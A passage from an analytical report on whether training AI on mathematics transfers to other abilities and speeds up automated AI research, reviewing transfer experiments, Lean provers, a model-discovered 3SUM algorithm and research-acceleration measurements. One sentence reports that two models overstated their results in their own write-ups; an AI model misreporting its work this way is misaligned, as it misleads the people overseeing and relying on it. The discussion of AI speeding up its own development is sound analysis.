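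The results since then only partly fit these aims. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the ten results that OpenAI released in 2026 came from internal development and testing of Astra, its next large language model. So a general model can do research mathematics, but this doesn't show that work on mathematics made the model better at anything else. Wei expressed that idea as a hope, and companies have an obvious interest in presenting a medal as a step towards AGI. Companies' work on general reasoning may improve mathematics more than their work on mathematics improves general reasoning. In that case, a grant for mathematics would add less to the danger than the critics think.

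The case against speeding up mathematical AI therefore depends on two empirical claims, that training on mathematics makes models better at other tasks and that skill at proving theorems helps AI do AI research. Much of the worry about talent also depends on these claims, since moving a number theorist to work on provers is harmful mainly if the provers advance something dangerous.

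## Does training on mathematics make models better at other things?

Opponents of mathematical AI and many of the people who build it both assume that when a model gets better at mathematics, it also gets better at much else. Researchers have tested this mostly on small open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Whether the gains transfer depends heavily on how the model learns mathematics, and the size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it.

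### Two ways to teach a model mathematics

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns by imitating worked solutions. The developer collects the solutions, often from a stronger model, and trains the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in them. Training penalizes different wording even when the mathematics is correct, so the model learns the style of the solutions along with the mathematics.

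Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts instead, and in mathematics usually only the final answer counts. A common version, group relative policy optimisation, compares several attempts at the same problem. If the attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, attempt $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of a model's 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore builds on what the model can already do some of the time, which is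 a reason to expect it to disturb the model's other abilities less.

### One model, trained only on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. For two other copies, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions to imitate, and the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers. The teacher reasoned at length before answering in one set of solutions ("thinking") and answered directly in the other. These are the scores, in per cent:

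| Test | Before training | Fine-tuned, thinking | Fine-tuned, direct | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 (school competition problems) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
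| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

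Reinforcement learning improved the model on all 12 tests. Its programming score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent, although the reinforcement learning included no programming problems. This result matters most for the dispute about safety because it is the sort of transfer that critics of mathematical AI worry about.

The copy that imitated long solutions became almost as good at mathematics and science but worse at programming, and it did badly on all four everyday tests. It scored 2.3 per cent on HaluEval, where guessing true or false would score about 50 per cent. The model had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the scoring software recognised, which would be a nuisance for users but is different from losing the underlying ability.

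Huan and colleagues also measured how far each copy's predictions had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models predict every token with the same probabilities. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence was 0.019 for the reinforcement-learning copy and 0.283 for the copy fine-tuned on direct answers. When asked for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the reply, while fine-tuning had changed 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if the fine-tuned model were working on a hard mathematics problem.

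The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times as high as reinforcement learning did, for about the same number of updates. The two methods optimise different things, so their learning rates are not directly comparable, but fine-tuning at a lower rate might have done less damage.

### How much transfer?

To put a number on transfer, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index. It uses relative gains, so a rise from 10 to 15 per cent counts as a gain of 50 per cent. If training takes the score on test $i$ from $s_i$ to $t_i$, the average relative gain over a group of $n$ tests is

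$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{t_i}{s_i} - 1\right).$$

The index for other kinds of reasoning (science, programming, planning and healthcare exams) divides that group's average by the average for mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{other}}}{G_{\text{math}}}.$$

An index of 100 means the relative gain elsewhere equals the relative gain in mathematics, and a negative index means the model got worse elsewhere as it improved in mathematics.

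For the reinforcement-learning copy, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 328, 309, 45 and 21 per cent, an average of 176. On the other reasoning tests they are 35, 37, 511 and 7 per cent, an average of 148. The index, which is the second average as a percentage of the first, is therefore about 84. The published figure is 79.6, which comes from using average gains in percentage points (20.8 divided by 26.2) instead of relative gains. The same substitution explains the published figure for the copy fine-tuned on long solutions.

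That discrepancy matters much less than the 511 per cent from ACPBench. Without that test, the average relative gain falls to 26 per cent and the index to 15.

| Training | Published index | Index by the definition | Without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| Fine-tuned, thinking | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| Fine-tuned, direct | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |

The original model scored 10.7 per cent on ACPBench, less than guessing would earn on multiple-choice questions with four options. All three methods raised its score to between 65 and 70 per cent. This improvement looks enormous relative to such a low starting score, but the original model probably often failed to answer in the expected form, so any training that fixed this would have multiplied its score.

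The index can be misleading. The copy fine-tuned on direct answers has by far the highest index, although it got worse at programming and healthcare questions. Its index is so high partly because the formula divides by the gain in mathematics, which was very small for this copy.

A measure in percentage points has problems too, but it is less sensitive to a low starting score. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning gained an average of 9.5 points on the other reasoning tests and 26.2 points in mathematics, a ratio of 36 per cent. One training run therefore gives 15, 36 or 84, depending on reasonable-looking choices about what to count. All three figures are positive, so the experiment is decent evidence that transfer happened but poor evidence of how much. (The printed average of 60.0 for this copy on the other reasoning tests is also wrong, since its four scores average 51.)

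The researchers also evaluated more than 20 models that other people had trained for reasoning. They say that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains, but this is true mainly of the everyday tests. Of the 15 models they give indices for, all nine fine-tuned ones have a negative index on those tests, compared with one of the six trained by reinforcement learning. On other kinds of reasoning, which should matter more to someone worried about dangerous capabilities, 14 of the 15 have a positive index. Low starting scores may have inflated some of these figures too, and some of the models learned from more than mathematics.

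### Learning to think for longer

In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on short mathematical solutions mixed with general conversation. With each of the two sets of solutions they tried, the model did worse on six of eight general reasoning tests than the same model trained on conversation alone. (They report seven and eight tests in the text, but their table shows six for both sets.) Further pretraining on mathematical text worked better, and one model trained this way improved on six of the eight tests.

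Training on long solutions had a very different effect. LIMO is a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on just 817 mathematics problems, with solutions that include checks and alternative approaches. It scored higher than the original model on all six general tests. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, its score rose from 26.4 to 44.5 per cent, and its average answer grew from 683 to 2,710 tokens. Zhou and colleagues trained a similar model on solutions that GPT-4o had shortened, and it scored lower than the model it started from on five of the six tests.

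LIMO's 817 training problems probably taught it to spend longer using abilities it already had, since so few problems are unlikely to have taught it much mathematics, let alone logic. This counts as transfer, but a model can learn to think at length only once, and frontier models already do so. Another thousand mathematics problems would not give them the same boost, so results like this one may overstate what further mathematical training would do for the most capable systems.

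The results for reinforcement learning are mostly positive too. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics improved from 54.8 to 63.9 per cent on a logic test and from 79.8 to 91.4 on a programming test, but stayed at 53.0 in science. A smaller model, already specialised in mathematics, fell from 64.0 to 50.6 in programming after fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

More recent results are mixed on whether mathematics is especially useful for training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares training on mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning. Training on mathematics transferred best and helped in all three other fields, although the figures are statistical bounds on performance, not plain scores. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning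 on mathematics accounted for most of the improvement on seven general reasoning tests, and adding games helped a little more.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Some of the transfer from mathematics may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general. In the same experiments, rewards from an automatic answer checker soon stopped helping on open-ended tasks, where a model needed feedback on the quality of its replies. A survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), attributes strong transfer from mathematics, code and science to how much of each a model saw in pretraining, which suggests that later training draws out ability the model already has.

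### Specialising in Lean

Almost all of this evidence concerns informal mathematics, often problems with a short final answer that can be checked. Training a model to write formal proofs can have nearly the opposite effect.

Goedel-Prover-V2 is an open prover based on Qwen3-32B, a general model. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics and then used reinforcement learning on Lean alone. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affected tool use, the ability to call outside software such as a database or a weather service. Qwen3-32B scored 89.4 per cent on a standard tool-use test. After the fine-tuning, the prover scored 4.6 per cent, even though its instructions explicitly told it to use tools. The reinforcement learning then raised its score to 18.1 per cent.

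The researchers then trained the fine-tuned prover on 100 examples of searching Lean's mathematical library and using the results in a proof. Its score on the general test rose to 83.8 per cent, although the test used different tools and a different format for calling them than the training examples did. The share of undergraduate Lean problems it solved within 32 attempts also rose, from 21.5 to 25.8 per cent.

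The prover did not regain one part of the skill, knowing when not to call a tool. Some test questions offer only irrelevant tools, and the right response is to call none of them. The original model did this 80 per cent of the time. The specialised prover scored 95.8 per cent, but only because it hardly ever called any tool. After training on the 100 examples it scored 21.7 per cent, and even 18,000 examples raised this only to 49.2 per cent. Every example used a tool, so the model learned to call one even when none was relevant.

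Chung and colleagues conclude that specialisation had suppressed tool use without erasing it. That seems right, since 100 examples could hardly teach the skill from nothing. It is less clear that the examples had to be about Lean. Their tool calls came from Qwen3-32B, so the prover was in effect practising its own former behaviour. The experiment compares different numbers of Lean examples but includes no set from another field, so 100 examples about booking flights might have worked as well.

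A prover made by specialising a general model is not reliably limited, which matters for the hope that specialised provers would be safer to develop than general models. Goedel-Prover looked narrow, but anyone with the weights and 100 suitable examples could recover much of its general ability. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the stricter approach of training only on mathematics and computer science from the start, which would leave no suppressed general skills to recover.

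Other provers lost different abilities. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (2025) found that Kimina-Prover, another Lean specialist, was worse at ordinary mathematics problems than the general mathematical model it came from. *MathAdv* (2026) also separates mathematical reasoning from formal proof, and shows that provers can have a promising approach to a problem and still fail to write the proof. *Construction-Verification* (2026) found that specialised provers often ignored instructions to define a data structure first, and struggled to turn a description in ordinary language into a formal definition, a skill that verification depends on.

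The damage is not inevitable. *OptProver* (2026) describes a prover that improved on general undergraduate problems even after further training on optimisation problems, solving 49 instead of 42 within 32 attempts each. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used Lean to reward individual tactics as well as whole proofs, and also report better scores. But these results are all on formal mathematics, so they don't show whether the provers kept their other abilities.

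Even within mathematics, narrow training can distort a model's abilities. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model fine-tuned only on finding counterexamples improved from 13 to 55 per cent on MATH-500, but the share of true theorems it recognised as true fell from 27 per cent to zero. Reinforcement learning with a different reward for declining to answer then raised that share to 66 per cent, without any true theorems in the training data. The MATH-500 improvement warrants some caution because 13 per cent is a suspiciously low starting score, but the loss and recovery resemble what happened to Goedel-Prover's tool use.

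### Formal checks on ordinary reasoning

A formal checker can also help train a model that reasons in ordinary language. This training might transfer better than training only to write Lean, because the model practises the kind of reasoning that people would use it for.

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents PROOF-R1, a system that checks each step of a logical argument. For example, given that every manager has access to a building and that Alex is not a manager, a model might conclude that Alex has no access. The checker tests whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. Alex might have access for some other reason, so the checker rejects the step. During training, valid steps earn more reward, and a correct final answer earns credit only for the steps that support it.

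After training on a logic benchmark called ProverQA, a model also improved on two others. Its accuracy rose from 80.9 to 94.9 per cent on ProofWriter and from 88.9 to 90.9 per cent on FOLIO, which requires some rules of inference that the training did not cover. The share of its reasoning on FOLIO that passed the strictest checks also rose, from 39 to 60 per cent. This is transfer between similar tasks, since all three benchmarks ask whether a conclusion follows from premises stated in English, and the model also received the premises in formal logic. The transfer test also lacks a comparison with reinforcement learning on answers alone, which might have done as well without formal checks.

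*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean for a similar purpose. A model argues separately that a statement is true, that it is false, and that the premises do not settle it. Lean checks proofs for the first two arguments, and the model then chooses an answer. Across six logic benchmarks, the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 90.0 to 96.5 per cent. But all six benchmarks also supplied training questions, so the experiment does not measure transfer to a new field.

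This experiment shows how easily one can credit the wrong cause. Translating the questions into Lean raised accuracy from 80.7 to 90.0 per cent before any training. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised it to 92.7 per cent, but training with random rewards still reached 91.9 per cent, so most of the improvement from training did not depend on rewarding correct answers. Any study that attributes a gain of a few points to mathematics or logic needs a random-reward control.

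### Frontier models and a decisive experiment

The controlled experiments on mathematics described above used models of at most 32 billion parameters. They show that, at this size, reinforcement learning on informal mathematics can improve programming, science and logic, and that fine-tuning can easily damage other abilities, especially when the solutions are short or in Lean. They don't show how much of the improvement is new ability and how much comes from longer answers and better use of what the model already knew.

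The closest larger-scale evidence comes from programming. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The model's scores on six outside benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. Of 20 software projects that take several hours each, it completed five after training, up from one. A comparison of its work before and after training suggested that it had learned "a way of finishing work" that applies to any task of this general kind, but little new about the subject matter. Persistence learned from long proofs could plausibly transfer too, but the experiment did not include any proofs.

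OpenAI's researchers said in 2025 that they wanted methods that work beyond mathematics, and general models have since become excellent at mathematics. Neither fact shows how much mathematical training contributed to other abilities. Frontier models learn from mathematics, code and much else, so progress in one field may come from training in another or from an increase in model size. Even among open projects, most train on a single field and report gains only in that field, according to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026).

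A company could settle the question by taking one frontier-scale model before reinforcement learning and training several copies with the same amount of computing:

- One copy gets the company's usual mixture of tasks without any mathematics.
- Another gets the same mixture, with informal mathematics in place of some of the other tasks.
- A third gets formal proofs in place of those tasks.
- A control copy gets the mixture without mathematics but with random rewards.

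The researchers would then test every copy on new problems in programming, science and AI research, with the same limit on answer length. They would report gains in percentage points and repeat each run, since differences of a point or two can arise by chance.

Comparing mathematics with other training matters because the company would otherwise use its computers to train on something else. Even if mathematics improves a model a great deal, it adds nothing to the pace of AI progress if the tasks it displaced would have improved the model just as much. Suppose the company's models normally gain 2 points a month on these tests, and the copy trained on informal mathematics finishes 1 point ahead of the copy without it. The mathematics has then advanced general capability by about half a month, which is an estimate of $m_c$ in the accounting rule. If the copy trained on mathematics finishes level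 or behind, the critics lose much of their case against that kind of training. A funder could run a cheaper version of this experiment on a large open model, and would learn more about the risk of its own grants than from another score on a mathematics benchmark.

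## Does proving theorems help to automate AI research?

Critics of mathematical AI worry most about its effect on AI research, which could arise in several ways. Theorems could lead to faster algorithms that AI developers then use. Developers could apply proof search to the code and chips that AI runs on. Hard proofs and AI research could also both depend on the ability to work coherently on one problem for a long time, so that a model that improves at one also improves at the other. However, a model can gain ten points on a programming test without getting any better at inventing ways to train models.

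### Faster algorithms from theorems

AI's most striking result about algorithms concerns two old problems. In 3SUM, a computer has to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths, it has to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points. The textbook methods take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps. Nobody had lowered either exponent in decades of work, so theorists hypothesized that nobody could, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses in October with algorithms that take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps.

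An internal Anthropic model discovered the central algorithm after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result. A model used Lean only after they had finished the paper, to check the main theorems.

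The algorithm multiplies a tall, thin matrix ($N$ rows and $D$ columns) by a short, wide one ($D$ rows and $N$ columns) when only some of the $N^2$ entries of the product are wanted. Fast methods of matrix multiplication calculate every entry. The new algorithm adapts one such method, published in 1982, which repeatedly splits the multiplication into smaller ones, and it carries out only those that some wanted entry needs. Many wanted entries need the same smaller multiplications, so the total comes to slightly less than $N^2$ steps. Theorists had already shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this kind, in order to argue that such problems were hard. The same translations now make 3SUM and shortest paths easier to solve.

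The practical saving is tiny. If we ignore constant factors, the old method for 3SUM takes

$$\frac{n^2}{n^{1.9992}} = n^{0.0008}$$

times as many steps as the new one. For a billion numbers this is about 1.017, a saving of 1.6 per cent. To halve the number of steps, $n$ would have to be $2^{1250}$, which has 377 digits. And the constants cannot be ignored, because a new method that was even 2 per cent slower for other reasons would lose its whole advantage at a billion inputs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constants enormous and the algorithms potentially impractical in their current form, although they are sure that the exponents can be improved.

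Language models multiply thin matrices all the time, but their inputs are far too short for this result to apply. In attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others, it compares $N$ tokens using lists of $D$ numbers, and some designs calculate only selected comparisons. The main version of the theorem requires $N$ to be at least $D^{18}$. With $D = 64$, a common choice, that is about $3 \times 10^{32}$ tokens. A more general version, with smaller savings, would still need about $10^{15}$ tokens.

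Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has saved computing resources in practice. In this system, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that a scheduling rule found this way recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. A faster routine for multiplying matrices also cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent. These percentages are no larger than the theoretical saving for 3SUM, but Google measured them on real machines, where constant factors matter and moving data can take longer than the arithmetic.

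The evidence for these savings came from running programs, and nobody had to prove a theorem about their speed. AlphaEvolve also discovered a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, but Gemini's training became faster because of a separate change in how a program divides a large multiplication into pieces. A future theorem could be more useful, and a practical improvement in matrix multiplication would be valuable to every AI company. So far, though, new theorems about algorithms have sped up AI development very little compared with trial and error.

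### Proofs about code and chips

A prover could also help engineers accept changes that would otherwise be too risky. If an AI rewrites a program to run faster, engineers don't need to read the new version once they have a proof that it always gives the same output as the old one. Chip designers already use formal methods for this purpose, because mistakes in a manufactured chip are very expensive to correct. When AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, the change had to pass checks that the circuit still calculated the right function.

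The software that trains neural networks is less suited to this, because computers round numbers. On a computer that keeps about 16 significant digits, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ comes out as 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ comes out as 1. Many ways of speeding up a program change the order of additions, so it is impossible to prove that the faster version gives exactly the same results as the original, even when the difference is harmless. An engineer could try to prove that the difference stays below some limit, but running both versions and comparing the results is usually easier.

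Besides, many of the most valuable changes are meant to alter the output. A new training method is better if the trained model makes fewer mistakes, and researchers have to train a model to find out.

OpenAI's measurements of its own agents give some evidence of how far mathematical ability carries over to AI research. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex inference coding tasks, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*. Inference code runs a trained model for its users and has to be both correct and fast, so if skill at proof soon carried over to all exact technical work, it should help here. The figures are for October, when OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers. The comparison is loose because the internal model that produced those papers may not be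 the one OpenAI's researchers were using as an agent.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* claims that AI research consists largely of optimising software, running experiments and building interfaces, and that much of it reduces to software engineering. If so, better coding agents would speed up AI research much more directly than better provers would.

### Proof and research as long tasks

The most plausible connection between theorem proving and AI research is that both require sustained work. To prove a hard theorem, a model has to break the problem into parts, give up on approaches that fail, remember what it has tried and notice its own mistakes. A researcher running a long series of experiments has to do the same. In the session that produced the 3SUM algorithm, for example, the model stayed productive without help for 16 million tokens, far more than anyone could write by hand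 in a year.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this ability by a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

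METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly argues, from two case studies, that most benchmarks of AI research cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

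OpenAI's data on its own researchers' work are more encouraging for anyone hoping to automate research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the estimated share of two- to four-hour research tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The share for four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the increase may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

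The research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. In October 2026 it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. GPT-5.6 Sol also found the gap in Critch's published proof about cooperating programs, so a model can be good enough at mathematics to correct an expert and still be poor at inventing training methods. The test does not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have done even worse without its mathematical ability.

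The gap is probably due to differences in feedback. In mathematics, a model can often discover that an idea is wrong by reasoning longer, and a kernel can check whether a formal proof is valid. In AI research, an idea can look excellent on paper but fail in training, or work in a small model but fail in a large one. Persistence helps in both fields, but in AI research each mistake uses computing time and the results are noisy.

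### Whether mathematics came first

If proving theorems helps automate research, one might expect progress in mathematics to come first. The table compares some milestones from 2026.

| 2026 | Mathematics and proof | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| February–March | By now a general model has converted zlib to Lean and proved it correct | Claude leads under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development; OpenAI's agents complete 23% of two- to four-hour tasks |
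| August | An internal OpenAI model has solved ten long-standing problems | Claude leads 26% of the work at Anthropic |
| October | 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses refuted; OpenAI releases 722 papers | OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour tasks |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | METR's staff find no AI-designed evaluation useful |

Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so its exact values deserve some caution, but the rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is too large to dismiss.

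AI clearly reached a high level in mathematics before it did in AI research. It won gold at the olympiad in July 2025, when it led almost none of the research at Anthropic, and had proved the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026. This fits Kumar's claim that mathematics is ahead, but the lead is hard to measure because the mathematics column lists companies' best results, while the success rates in the research column include failures.

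The order of events doesn't show that one caused the other. Computers can check mathematics and much of the coding in AI research, so reinforcement learning would improve both even if neither helped the other. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general index of AI capability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and companies' greater use of reinforcement learning. It came before most of the mathematical achievements, so they look more like a result of the speedup than its cause.

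Causation could also run the other way. If AI helps researchers build better models, those models will be better at mathematics too. OpenAI's researchers said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Any improvement in that model's mathematics would be partly due to automated research.

Google DeepMind's experience is some evidence against the view that mathematics drives research automation. The company built AlphaProof and led in formal mathematics in 2024, but in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Although AI was writing most of its production code, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published at the end of November, however, the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.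 The October statement is better evidence for the period it covers because it came with measurements, but the situation may have changed since.

### How much research consists of theory

A prover that speeds up only the mathematics in AI research cannot speed up the research as a whole by much. If theory takes 5 per cent of the time, making it instant speeds up research by a factor of $1/(1 - 0.05) \approx 1.053$, or about 5 per cent, so twelve months of progress would take 11.4 months. Nobody knows the true share, but theory is a small part of what AI researchers do. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in AI research under six categories, which OpenAI used to classify its agents' work: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Proofs would mostly fall under designing, along with research ideas and engineering plans. OpenAI also expects that, as other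 tasks get faster, researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and that computing power will become a tighter limit.

This calculation helps to interpret the largest speed-up measured so far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had access to internal data and staff, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Globaia's summary, METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up was due to AI, mostly from AI helping researchers rather than working alone.

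If these estimates are right, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If AI had only made proofs instant, theory would have had to take up about 40 per cent of the work to produce this speedup, which is not believable. Most of the speedup must have come from other uses of AI, such as writing code and running experiments. The estimate is uncertain, because METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

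The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that all other work takes as long as before. A model that is very good at mathematics might also be good at choosing which experiments to run, which would reduce the other work too. In an invented example, a year of research is 5 per cent theory, 15 per cent designing experiments, 30 per cent writing code for them and 50 per cent running them. If theory takes no time and nothing else changes, 95 per cent of the work remains. But if better design also halves the number of experiments needed, coding falls to 15 per cent and running to 25. With the 15 per cent for design, that leaves 55 per cent of the original work, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast.

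The 3SUM algorithm gives some support to this reply. The model challenged the assumption underlying the constructions it was supposed to improve, which goes beyond proving a given statement. It also found a matrix multiplication identity that worked, after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Picking a promising approach from many possibilities is much of what people mean by research judgement.

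But this was judgement about mathematics, and AI's judgement about AI research seems to have improved more slowly. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and mentioned reasoning, novelty and reliability as difficulties. Since then, AI's mathematical reasoning has gone from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis, yet researchers at OpenAI still complain about its judgement. If mathematical reasoning and research judgement were the same skill, the complaint should have faded by now, and it may be starting to. When asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the same researchers credited people, but they gave Codex some of the credit for Astra's successor, and one had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

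Excellent judgement would not remove the limit on computing. Some economists have argued that extra research labour achieves little unless computing grows with it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's speed-up rules out the strongest versions of this view, because AI labour roughly doubled the pace without a shortage of computing preventing it, but still finds it plausible that computing will become a bottleneck later. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

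Whether to fund a prover depends a good deal on what the model practises in training. A model rewarded for proving statements it is given gets little practice at deciding what is worth investigating. AlphaProof, which set some of its own problems, got slightly more. A system that chose its own conjectures and learned which were fruitful would practise much more of the judgement that automated AI research still seems to lack. Mathematicians would probably find such a system more useful too, so the grants that look best for mathematics may be the ones that add most to $m_c$.

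## Does cheap proof help defenders more than attackers?

A prover would affect computer security even if it did nothing for AI research, because both attackers and defenders can use it. In a September 2024 note, Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author, asked which side would gain more. The note describes an advantage for attackers and gives two reasons to expect defenders to catch up.

### Searching for attacks and searching for designs

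An attacker faces a system that already exists and needs only one input that breaks it. Trying inputs one at a time is slow, but a prover can rule out whole classes of them at once. If it proves that no message shorter than 512 bytes can reach the vulnerable part of a program, for instance, the attacker can skip every short message. A defender can use the same proofs but has to find a design that no attack breaks, so the defender's search covers designs as well as attacks:

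$$\text{attacker: find } a \text{ such that } a \text{ breaks } d \qquad \text{defender: find } d \text{ such that no } a \text{ breaks } d$$

Here $d$ is a design and $a$ is an attack. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 possible designs and a million possible attacks on each, and one proof can deal with 1,000 attacks. The attacker faces a single design, so has at most 1,000 classes of attack to examine. A defender who works through the designs one by one may have to examine 1,000 classes for each design, or a million in total.

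Omohundro's first reason for optimism is that both sides' proofs generalise. A proof that rules out some attacks on one design often relies on a feature that other designs share. If each proof covers 100 designs, the defender's million cases fall to 10,000. Defenders can also reuse proven components. Once someone has proved a file parser correct, engineers can build it into any number of systems without proving it again. Reuse also helps attackers, since a flaw in a popular component exposes every system that contains it, but it doesn't help them if the component really has no flaw.

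But the argument assumes that defenders can choose the software's design. Most existing software has never been formally verified, so attackers can start searching it for flaws today, while defenders have to repair or replace it. Defenders may eventually gain the advantage, but they may be worse off for some years first.

### Verified systems under attack

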